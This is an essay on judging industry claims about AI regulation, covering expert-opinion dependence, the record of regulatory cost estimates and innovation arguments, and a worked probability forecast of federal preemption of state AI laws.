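In December 2025, negotiators dropped an independent audit requirement from New York's AI safety law, so anyone who called mandatory audits unrealistic that month had good evidence. Illinois enacted an audit requirement the following July. The arguments for and against audits were much the same in both months, but the two states' politics differed.

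"Unrealistic" can mean that a policy won't pass, that nobody could comply with it, or that it is a bad idea. Suppose most AI companies oppose a bill. A legislative aide reasonably infers that it will struggle to pass and calls it unrealistic in a memo. The aide's boss takes this to mean that the bill is a bad idea and repeats the word to a reporter. Soon the bill has a reputation for bad design, although nobody has found a fault in it. The same confusion can favour companies' proposals, as when calling an override of state laws "inevitable" makes it sound wise.

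### How options drop off the list

Some policies disappear this way before anyone drafts a bill. The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government in the late 1970s for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described communities of specialists, including committee staff, officials, academics and lobbyists, who constantly propose and revise ideas. The ideas that survive tend to look technically workable, match the specialists' values, and seem likely to fit the budget and be accepted by politicians and the public.

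Specialists save legislators time by narrowing the policy options, but a legislator who receives three options can't tell why a fourth was left out. The specialists may have found that it wouldn't work, or they may only have expected companies to fight it. The difference matters more in AI policy because many congressional offices rely on industry for technical briefings.

Philosophers separate whether a policy is feasible from whether it is desirable. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) defines a state of affairs as feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about, and proposes two tests. An outcome fails the first if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of physics. The second measures how probable the outcome is given soft constraints, such as institutions or economic conditions, which can change. Critics doubt that anyone can clearly separate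 hard constraints from soft ones, and some argue that "feasible" has several legitimate meanings, so anyone who rejects a proposal as infeasible should say which one they mean.

Corporate opposition is an unusual soft constraint because the people who cite it may also control it. When a company calls a rule unrealistic because the industry will never accept it, the company is partly describing its own plans.

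Feasibility still matters to anyone deciding what to do. *Feasibility constraints for political theories* (Lawford-Smith 2010) argues that theories meant to guide action should take it seriously. Suppose a legislator has time to promote one of two bills. The first would do 100 units of good and has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the second would do 30 units and has a 40 per cent chance. The expected benefits are 5 and 12 units, so the legislator should promote the second. But the first is still the better policy, and promoting it becomes the better use of time if its chance of passing rises above 12 per cent. A legislator who had dismissed it as unreasonable would probably not notice that its chances had improved.

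However, a rule that nobody could comply with is itself flawed. A law requiring developers to prove that a model can never cause harm would be a bad law even if it passed unanimously.

### Whether forty supporters count forty times

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a novice who has to choose between experts who disagree. Counting the supporters on each side can mislead the novice if the supporters haven't judged the question for themselves. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

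Suppose the novice already knows that one expert, X, believes a claim, and then learns that Y believes it too. The likelihood ratio for Y's agreement is

chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false

If Y copies X blindly, both chances are 100 per cent and the ratio is 1. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X 80 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add weight, Y needs some chance of noticing X's mistakes. Y could have separate evidence, or could listen to X's reasons, look for objections X missed and find that they fail.

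Suppose one firm writes a letter claiming that a proposed rule is unworkable, and 39 others sign it. If each of the 39 had an 80 per cent chance of signing when the claim was true and a 75 per cent chance when it was false, each signature is only 1.07 times as likely when the claim is true. If the firms decided separately, all 39 signatures together are about 12 times as likely. That is strong evidence, unless other firms refused to sign and are not listed in the letter. Ten refusals would cut the ratio to about 1.3.

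Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but rejects the principle that dependent opinions never add weight. He thinks that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that correcting this mistake also changes how people should judge rumours. If people pass on only the rumours that fit what they already know, a rumour that has passed through several of them may deserve a little more trust than one that has not.

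Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) explains with a story about cheating in a logic exam. A student sees that Anna has one answer and that Beth and Chad both have another. If Chad copied Beth, two against one is not much of a majority. For Lackey, it matters how Chad copied. His agreement adds support for the answer if he checked Beth's working or had good reason to think her reliable, but not if he would have copied anyone.

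Barnett replies that even careful judgement sometimes adds no weight. In his example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people go by the chickens' strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely. The millions did not copy one another, and each had good grounds for using the method, but anyone who knew one of their answers could have predicted the rest. Barnett concludes that when people are certain in advance to agree, their opinions should count as one.

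For a letter from forty firms, these views differ less than they seem to. A firm that used its judgement in Lackey's sense could usually have refused to sign, so it also passes Goldman's test. Barnett's test is the most useful because an outsider can apply it, by asking which firms were certain to sign once the first had. If 35 of the others belong to the trade body that organised the letter and always sign its letters, the remaining four deserve most of the attention. Forty firms that each carefully ran the same consultant's cost model are like Barnett's millions. The formula for the effective number of independent voices covers the cases in between, where agreement was likely but not certain.

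None of these tests catches a firm that exercises excellent judgement about its own interests and signs for that reason alone.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of independence, deciding for oneself and having a different perspective, and argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely because they allow more varied criticism. Forty AI developers who decide separately about a testing rule have only the first kind, since they all judge it as sellers.

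### What companies know

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) note in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* that the firms a rule would cover generally know more than regulators or advocacy groups about how to comply with it. An AI developer knows how long its safety tests take, how many staff can run them and which results it could publish without helping an attacker. TechNet told Illinois legislators that auditors had no national standards to guide them. The legislators could check that claim, and TechNet's interest in the answer did not make it false.

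Agreement among firms also deserves more weight when it goes against their interests. If developers who oppose a rule admit that it would be cheap, it probably won't cost more than they estimate. Developers who want the rule are probably not exaggerating when they warn that it would be expensive. An aide who gets figures from both groups can often treat the opponents' estimate as a rough upper limit on the cost and the supporters' estimate as a rough lower limit.

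Officials sometimes forget the limits of this knowledge. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* argues that governments treat the chief executives of AI companies as impartial experts. In 2023 Senator John Kennedy invited OpenAI's Sam Altman to tell a Senate committee "what rules to implement". Altman could tell the senators what a test would cost, but that did not qualify him to decide how much risk the public should accept.

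### How cost predictions have turned out

The longest record of such predictions comes from environmental and workplace safety rules. In 1974 American regulators proposed limiting workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, to one part per million. The president of Firestone's plastics division said the industry was heading for "economic disaster". The regulators adopted the limit. Researchers at the Wharton School later put the total cost at about $20 million a year, according to The American Prospect. The price of the plastic rose by about 6 per cent.

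Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared the actual costs of 28 rules with predictions made by regulators, not companies. The total cost was lower than predicted for 14 rules and higher for only 3. The other 11 predictions were about right, which the study's 1999 draft defined as within 25 per cent. These results only partly favour supporters of regulation. Total costs were often low because the rules had reduced pollution less than expected, partly through incomplete compliance, so the regulators may have overestimated the benefits too. For the two main American agencies in the study, estimates of the cost per unit were too low about as often as too high.

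Industry's own estimates have a worse record. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reviewed ten surveys of predicted and actual costs. One, by Hart Hodges, looked mainly at industry's predictions for 12 rules. All 12 were too high, and 11 were more than double the actual cost. In an earlier survey of five rules, industry overestimated the capital costs of four, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overestimated those of three.

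Firms can overestimate the cost of a policy without lying, because they may not look for the cheapest way to comply until they have to. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 major EPA rules and found that, for nearly 70 per cent of them, firms complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had expected. Companies complain when a regulator's estimate is too low, but nobody has a strong reason to correct one that is too high.

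Simpson, who worked at the EPA, doubts that regulators are biased. Suppose nine rules in ten cost 50 units and the tenth costs 550. The average is 100, so an unbiased regulator who can't tell which rule is the expensive one will predict 100 every time and overestimate nine times out of ten. Simpson tested 18 rules with usable figures and found no clear evidence that regulators' estimates were wrong on average, though with so few rules the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. Individual estimates were very inaccurate. One rule cost nearly five times the prediction, and another less than a tenth of it.

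Regulators' worst underestimates of cost can come from assuming that a technology will be ready on time. The EPA expected advanced biofuels to develop faster than they did. Economists used the price of the credits that fuel suppliers had to hold as an upper limit on the cost, and in 2013 that price exceeded the agency's estimate by as much as 1,400 per cent. Regulators could make the same mistake with an AI rule that depended on a reliable way of marking machine-written text, if nobody had yet invented one.

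A reader with no other information could start by halving an industry's cost estimate for a rule it opposes. Half is only a first guess, because researchers usually study rules they can find data on, and those rules mostly concerned pollution and workplace safety. AI developers have no equivalent of a cheaper chemical process to lower the cost of a safety audit, although they may well automate much of the work.

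### Whether AI rules stifle innovation

Companies often object to AI rules more because of the innovation they expect to lose than because of the cost of complying. Evidence on compliance costs can't refute this objection, because official estimates usually leave out discouraged investment and slower innovation, and nobody can count the products that companies never built. Harrington and colleagues cite models of the whole economy in which the long-run cost of regulation is 30 to 50 per cent higher than what firms spend on compliance. Small firms may also suffer most, since a safety plan costs about as much to write for ten customers as for ten million.

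The objection that regulation stifles innovation is much stronger against a rule that makes developers wait for approval than against one that makes them publish a safety plan. Suppose a developer with revenue of $500 million a year has to spend $2 million a year on an audit. The audit would cost 0.4 per cent of revenue, or 0.6 per cent after adding half again for wider effects, which is unlikely to stifle innovation. But if the rule delayed a product earning $50 million a month by one month, the delay would cost 25 times as much as the audit.

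SB 1047's exemption for developers below its spending threshold also matters. Despite the exemption, eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that they were "very concerned" about the bill's effect on California's innovation economy. Critics of such warnings point to the companies' inconsistency. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the concentration of power in AI, noted in 2025 that Altman had told Congress that regulation was "essential" and that OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047 fifteen months later.

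That is a reason to discount general statements of support for regulation, but it is not evidence about SB 1047, since someone can want regulation and still think a particular bill would do harm. Better evidence is becoming available from California's later law, SB 53. It has applied since January 2026, so a developer that expected it to slow research can now name any project it postponed and the provision responsible.

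### Whether rules are pointless because AI is coming anyway

Some opponents argue instead that AI development is inevitable because companies in several countries are building similar systems, and if one stops, the others will carry on. Once a developer publishes a model for download, anyone can copy it, and no government can recall every copy. A country that restricts its own developers might therefore give up influence over the technology without preventing anything.

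This is a serious argument against one state or country banning a kind of research on its own. It is weaker against rules on how companies test and sell their products, because a government can apply those rules to every company that sells in its territory, wherever the company does its research. Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, rules can affect how safe it is and who pays when it fails.

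The argument depends on how much work would move elsewhere. Suppose developers under a country's rules do 70 per cent of the world's advanced AI work, with a 4 per cent chance of a serious accident on each project, while other developers have a 6 per cent chance. The average is 4.6 per cent. A testing rule that halves the regulated developers' risk to 2 per cent lowers the average to 3.2 per cent if no work moves. If half of the regulated work moves to developers outside the rules, the average returns to 4.6 per cent, so the rule helps only if less than half moves. Someone who calls the rule pointless should therefore have evidence that a large share of the work would leave.

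Companies that argue both that AI development is inevitable and that a rule would stifle it have to reconcile the two claims, because development that a rule can stifle is not inevitable. They can consistently answer that development is inevitable worldwide but that a rule could drive it out of one country. That is a prediction about relocation, which they can support by naming the projects they would move and explaining why customers in the regulated market would not keep those projects there.

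According to the AI Now Institute, the idea that "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will" gives governments an excuse to do nothing. The institute also relied on surveys in which most AI researchers doubted that existing methods would lead to human-level AI. Progress since then has weakened the case based on those surveys, but the argument about excuses doesn't depend on them. Inevitability is a claim about soft constraints, and the companies making it are among those whose choices will decide whether it comes true. When Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2026 that development should slow down, they at least implied that slowing would not be pointless.

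### Questions for anyone who signs

A journalist or legislative aide can learn more from a ten-minute call to one signatory of a 40-firm letter than from the other 39 names. The best person to speak to is someone who worked on the firm's position, because a press officer may know only what the letter says. The same questions can be put to a nonprofit that has signed a letter for stricter rules, but they should be about its grants and membership instead of sales.

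When a firm signs a joint letter about a policy, it helps to ask what the firm knows about the policy that others don't. A useful answer is specific, such as a developer saying that the proposed test takes six weeks and misses a known type of failure, and offering the results. If the firm repeats a figure from the letter, the next question is who calculated it and whether anyone at the firm checked it. A firm with no knowledge of its own may still be right, but its signature adds nothing to the argument.

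Goldman's test is whether the firm would have signed whatever the truth was, and few firms will admit that they would. A legislator can instead ask what would change the firm's position. A firm that opposes an audit rule might say that it would accept one with a recognised national standard or a later start date, which gives the legislator an amendment to try. If the firm can't think of any evidence or change to the text that would matter, a reader should treat its signature as a statement of interest. It also helps to ask what the firm predicted about the last rule it opposed, and what happened.

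A firm's answer to "What does the rule cost you?" should separate one-off costs from yearly ones and spending from delay, and it should leave out work the firm already does. Many large developers already publish safety frameworks, so a law that requires one costs them only what it adds. How the regulator will use the number also matters. Harrington and colleagues cite a model in which firms understate their costs if the regulator plans to charge a fee for pollution and overstate them if it plans to issue tradable permits.

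A firm may support a rule because it will hurt competitors more. When governments moved to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, du Pont's response seemed enlightened, but the company also owned patents on promising substitutes and may have seen a chance to gain market share. CFCs were still harmful, whatever du Pont's motive. A legislator's aide could ask a large AI developer whether a company a tenth of its size could afford the audits it supports, and then ask a company of that size. Different answers would not show that the audits are a bad idea, but the legislator may need to change the threshold or the fee.

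## A complete forecast worked from start to finish

This section estimates the probability that Congress will enact a law overriding some state AI laws by 31 December 2027, as someone might have estimated it in early December 2026. The enactment rates come from published counts. The other probabilities and the likelihood ratios are illustrative, and a reader with better information can replace them.

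### What counts as yes

This forecast uses the rules of Manifold's question about preemption by 3 January 2027, but with a later deadline. As before, a narrow override counts and an executive order doesn't. A law also counts if it contains federal regulation or merely penalises states for enforcing their own rules. Implicit preemption, in which a state rule gives way because it conflicts with a federal law that has no clause overriding it, doesn't count.

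These details change the probability. A Democratic Congress might pass national testing standards without a preemption clause, and the question would then resolve no even if journalists reported that the federal government had taken over from the states. A single clause protecting developers from one narrow kind of state lawsuit would be enough for it to resolve yes. The probability of an override as broad as the 2025 moratorium is much lower.

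The law must also be in force or signed by the last day of 2027. The annual defence bill usually becomes law in December, so a clause attached to it could miss the deadline by days.

### How often bills become law

In a typical two-year Congress, members introduce about 10,000 bills and about 300 become law, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* (2018). But a bill's text can also become law as a "hitchhiker" inside another bill. Counting hitchhikers raises the success rate from about 3 to about 6 per cent.

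For bills that get further, *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) has the best recent figures, covering 2017 to 2023.

| Stage reached | Became law on its own | Became law inside another bill |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced in either chamber | About 3% | About 3% |
| Senate bill that got past committee | 21% to 29% | 7% to 18% |
| House-passed bill that reached the Senate | 28% | 7% to 12% |

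An older Brookings count found that a higher share, 56 per cent, of House bills that survived committee since 1947 became law. Congress has become less productive since then, so the recent figures are a better guide. TribLive reported that the last full Congress enacted 274 measures, the fewest in a database that goes back to 1973.

The deadline lowers the rates further because the question closes after the new Congress's first year, and Congress tends to enact about two-thirds of its laws in its second year. Halfway through the current Congress, members had introduced nearly 11,000 measures and the president had signed 68, or 0.6 per cent, according to the think tank CEI. Quorum, a company that tracks legislation, puts the share at 0.9 per cent for 2021.

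Many enacted bills are also easy to pass. Both of Senator Mike Rounds's laws in the last Congress named post offices (Volden and Wiseman, 2025, *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*). A contested AI bill should do worse than average at each stage.

Supporters of preemption tried twice in 2025 to attach a clause to a bill that Congress had to pass. Bills whose text becomes law inside another bill are called hitchhikers, and in the last Congress the defence act carried more of them than any other law. Representative Don Bacon sponsored 59 bills in that Congress. None became law on its own, but the text of at least 11 ended up in other laws. Nobody seems to have published how often attempts to attach a clause succeed, which is the figure a forecaster most needs. Researchers find hitchhikers by comparing bills with finished laws, so they cannot detect a clause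 that negotiators considered and dropped.

A preemption bill stuck in committee can still become law as part of another bill. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* found that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. Among bills that got past committee, more became law on their own, so many of the bills enacted inside other measures must never have left committee. Tracking a bill by its number can therefore mislead. The bill that became the 900-page Affordable Care Act started as seven pages on mortgage help for military personnel.

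### A first estimate without the companies

None of these rates fits the question exactly. The rate for introduced bills is too low, because several bills could contain a preemption clause and only one has to pass. The rate for bills past committee is too high, because all pending bills expire on 3 January and the new Congress has not introduced any yet. Estimating each route separately is easier.

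A forecaster who had read the year-end bills and found no preemption clause might put the chance of preemption passing in the last weeks of the old Congress at 2 per cent. The 3 per cent calculated earlier from Manifold's March price can't be used here, because the traders already knew where the companies stood.

**A separate bill in 2027.** Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a committee approves a bill with a preemption clause. About 25 per cent of bills that get past committee become law on their own, and perhaps a third of those do so in the first year. Multiplying the three gives a 3.3 per cent chance.

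**A clause attached to another bill in 2027.** If there is a 50 per cent chance of a serious attempt, and a 10 per cent chance that such an attempt succeeds, which is within the table's range for hitchhikers, then the chance of success by this route is 5 per cent.

The chance that at least one route works is

1 − (0.98 × 0.967 × 0.95) ≈ 10 per cent

The figures of 40 and 50 per cent are guesses, and reasonable people could defend a total anywhere from 4 to 20 per cent. The 10 per cent total is well below the 24 per cent for challengers in the study of 98 lobbying issues, as it should be for an act of Congress within 13 months. The forecaster should write down the 10 per cent and the date before opening any file on the companies' positions.

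### Adjusting for Congress and the president

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Divided government generally seems to matter less than people expect. In Volden and Wiseman's figures, 31 per cent of Senate bills that got past committee became law by either route in 2019–20, when different parties held the two chambers. The share was the same in the previous Congress, when Republicans held both chambers and the presidency.

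Preemption is a special case because Republican leaders were its main sponsors. The draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a Democratic co-author and would have required audits twice a year, yet House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). But Democrats want national AI rules and may accept preemption to get them. A middle likelihood ratio of 0.7 seems fair, with a range of 0.4 to 1.2. It would be slightly lower if Republicans did not still control the last weeks of 2026.

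Every law in the base rates also faced a possible veto, so the first estimate already accounts for that risk. Only what is unusual about this president and this issue should change the estimate. President Trump has asked Congress for preemption, but in mid-September he remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Democrats would probably accept preemption only with strong rules attached, and he is most likely to veto that version. Given Democratic control, a middle estimate of the ratio might be 0.8, with a range from 0.5 to 1.1.

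Multiplying the first estimate's odds of 1 to 9 by 0.7 and 0.8 gives odds of 0.062, or a probability of 5.9 per cent. The forecaster records this as the forecast without the corporate signal.

### Adding the companies

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all prefer national standards to a patchwork of state rules. Suppose each is 1.2 times as likely to say so if a law is coming as if one is not. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of voices counts the three as 1.5 independent voices, so their combined likelihood ratio is 1.2 to the power 1.5, or about 1.3.

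The high value is 2, which is 1.3 multiplied by the ratio of 1.6 that an exceptional lobbying push might deserve, rounded to the nearest whole number. The low value is 0.9, because legislators who have just won elections in which voters were angry about AI may not want to be seen granting the industry's request.

With the middle value, the odds rise from 0.062 to 0.081, and the forecast rises from 5.9 to 7.5 per cent. The table shows how the forecast changes when one input moves to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

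| Input | Low, middle, high | Forecast at the low value | Forecast at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 4%, 10%, 20% | 3% | 15% |
| Control of Congress | 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 | 4% | 12% |
| The president | 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 | 5% | 10% |
| The companies | 0.9, 1.3, 2.0 | 5% | 11% |

The first estimate matters most, so an hour spent finding out what happened to earlier AI bills in committee would improve the forecast more than an hour spent on letters. This ranking depends on the range chosen for each estimate, though, and a forecaster who thought the industry might be decisive would choose a wider range for the companies.

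If all four inputs were at their low values, the forecast would be below 1 per cent, and if all were at their high values, it would be 40 per cent. Four separate judgements are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the forecaster can measure how far each input shifts the logarithm of the odds, square the shifts, add them and take the square root. This gives a range of about 2 to 20 per cent. Without the corporate signal, the same method gives 2 to 15 per cent. The signal moves the central forecast by less than two percentage points and the top of the range by five.

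### What would change the estimate

Each row below starts from 7.5 per cent and applies one event on its own.

| Event | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The old Congress ends without a preemption law | 0.8 | 6% |
| A new committee chair rules out any override | 0.5 | 4% |
| The White House says it would sign binding rules if they came with an override | 1.5 | 11% |
| A committee approves a bill with a preemption clause | 2 | 14% |
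| One chamber passes a defence bill containing the clause | 8 | 39% |
| No committee has acted by 1 October 2027 | 0.4 | 3% |
| Ten more companies sign a letter asking for a single national standard | 1.05 | 8% |

The ratios have to be consistent with the earlier estimates. If a committee vote was already 40 per cent likely, it can multiply the forecast by at most 2.5. The earlier forecast is the average of the chance of a law with the vote and the chance without it, weighted by how likely each outcome was, so it must be at least 40 per cent of the chance with the vote. A forecaster who wants to triple the estimate after a committee vote must have given the vote no more than a one in three chance.

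The June draft would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats until fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Members who care little about preemption might vote for such a bill to renew that law. If the new Congress pairs the two again, the forecast should rise somewhat.

### Using a market price without counting the companies twice

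Suppose a prediction market with the same rules and deadline stands at 15 per cent, and its traders already know about the corporate support and the Democratic victory. Someone who starts from 15 per cent and multiplies the odds by 1.3 for corporate support will get 19 per cent, but will have counted that support twice. Multiplying by 0.7 for the Democratic victory would be the same mistake.

A forecaster can safely start from the price if they then adjust only for things traders don't know, such as a conversation with a committee aide. Otherwise, they can finish the forecast separately and average it with the price. Averaging a forecast of 7.5 per cent with a price of 15 per cent gives about 11 per cent. The two share evidence, but their average stays between them, whereas multiplying can push the result past both. If only a dozen people have traded, the price might get a quarter of the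 weight, for a result of about 9 per cent.

A prediction market's price history can show how much weight traders gave an announcement. Suppose the price was 12 per cent the day before a joint letter and 15 per cent the day after. The odds rose from 0.136 to 0.176, so traders gave the letter a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. This works only if the market is heavily traded and no other relevant news came out between the two prices.

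An expert's estimate is easier to handle because the forecaster can ask for the reasons behind it. If a Washington analyst says 20 per cent because "the whole industry wants it", the forecaster has already used that evidence. If the analyst has heard that a committee chair is planning a markup, the forecaster should estimate a ratio for that fact and ignore the 20 per cent. The forecast recorded without the corporate signal should also leave out the market price and the expert's number.

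### Four errors and how to notice them

Counting each signatory as separate evidence can inflate a forecast. Giving ten members of one trade association a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would lift this forecast from 5.9 to 28 per cent. The forecast would rise whenever the list got longer, even if no new organisation had made its own decision. Over many forecasts made this way, bills with many corporate supporters would pass less often than predicted.

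A forecaster who treats every industry position as noise gives every company a ratio of 1, so the corporate signal never changes the forecast. This causes errors when a company's position changes. If OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would accept federal rules without an override, Congress could pass the rules alone. The forecast for preemption should then fall, but this forecaster would leave it unchanged.

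A forecaster may discount only the side they dislike. Suppose forty companies and forty advocacy groups sign opposing letters, with similar evidence of shared funding and a common draft behind each. A forecaster who sets the correlation at 0.8 for the companies and 0.2 for the groups is counting the companies as 1.2 independent voices and the groups as 4.5. If each independent voice changes the odds by a factor of 1.2, the companies change them by a factor of 1.25 and the groups by 2.3. The forecaster may not notice the bias, because each correlation looks plausible by itself. A colleague can help by removing the names and describing only who drafted each letter, who funds the signatories and how they joined. The forecaster then sets both correlations before learning which letter is which.

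A lopsided final vote does not prove that the result was obvious. If the Senate passes a defence bill containing a preemption clause by 88 votes to 10 in December 2027, commentators will probably say that preemption was always coming, but most of those 88 senators will have been voting for the defence budget. Forecasters may also remember being surer than they were, which they can check against their written forecast. A result that had a 7.5 per cent chance should happen about one time in thirteen, so its happening once does not show that the estimate was foolish. The 99 to 1 vote in 2025 can likewise make a clause's failure seem to have been obvious in advance.

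### Keeping two forecasts and scoring them

A forecaster can find out whether corporate positions help by recording two numbers for each question, one without them and one with them, and comparing their Brier scores (the average squared gaps, so lower is better). In this invented example, only the first pair of forecasts comes from the calculation above:

| Question | Without companies | With companies | Result | Squared gap without | Squared gap with |
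|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal override of state AI laws by the end of 2027 | 6% | 7.5% | No | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| State testing bill that trade groups oppose becomes law | 70% | 60% | Yes | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| State audit bill that two large developers support becomes law | 50% | 65% | Yes | 0.250 | 0.123 |
| Committee vote on a bill that large platforms oppose | 40% | 30% | No | 0.160 | 0.090 |
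| Average | | | | 0.126 | 0.095 |

The forecasts that used the companies' positions did better, but only because of the audit bill. Without it, both scores would be 0.085. Four questions are too few to tell whether the difference came from skill or luck.

The number needed depends on how far apart the two forecasts usually are. Suppose the forecast with the companies is exactly right, at probability *p*, and the forecast without them is off by a distance *d*. On an average question, the better forecast's squared gap is smaller by *d*². Chance makes that lead vary from one question to the next, with a standard deviation of 2*d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Over *n* questions, the standard deviation of the average lead shrinks by the square root of *n*. For the expected lead to be twice its standard deviation, a common test of whether a difference is more than luck,

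n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

| Gap between the two forecasts | Questions needed if the true chance is 50% | Questions needed if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 576 |
| 10 points | 400 | 144 |
| 20 points | 100 | 36 |

Even with that many questions, the better method has only about a 50% chance of passing the test. Raising the chance to 80% takes about twice as many questions. For questions like the one on preemption, where the forecasts are 1.6 points apart, the formula gives more than 4,000 questions, which is more AI bills than anyone is likely to forecast carefully.

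A forecaster can get useful evidence sooner by choosing questions on which the corporate signal should make a big difference, such as whether a committee will delete a clause that companies are fighting. A question adds nothing to the comparison if the forecasts being compared are identical. Related questions, such as those about five state bills copied from one model, add less than the same number of unrelated ones. If ten people each forecast the same forty bills, their four hundred forecasts are tested against only forty results.
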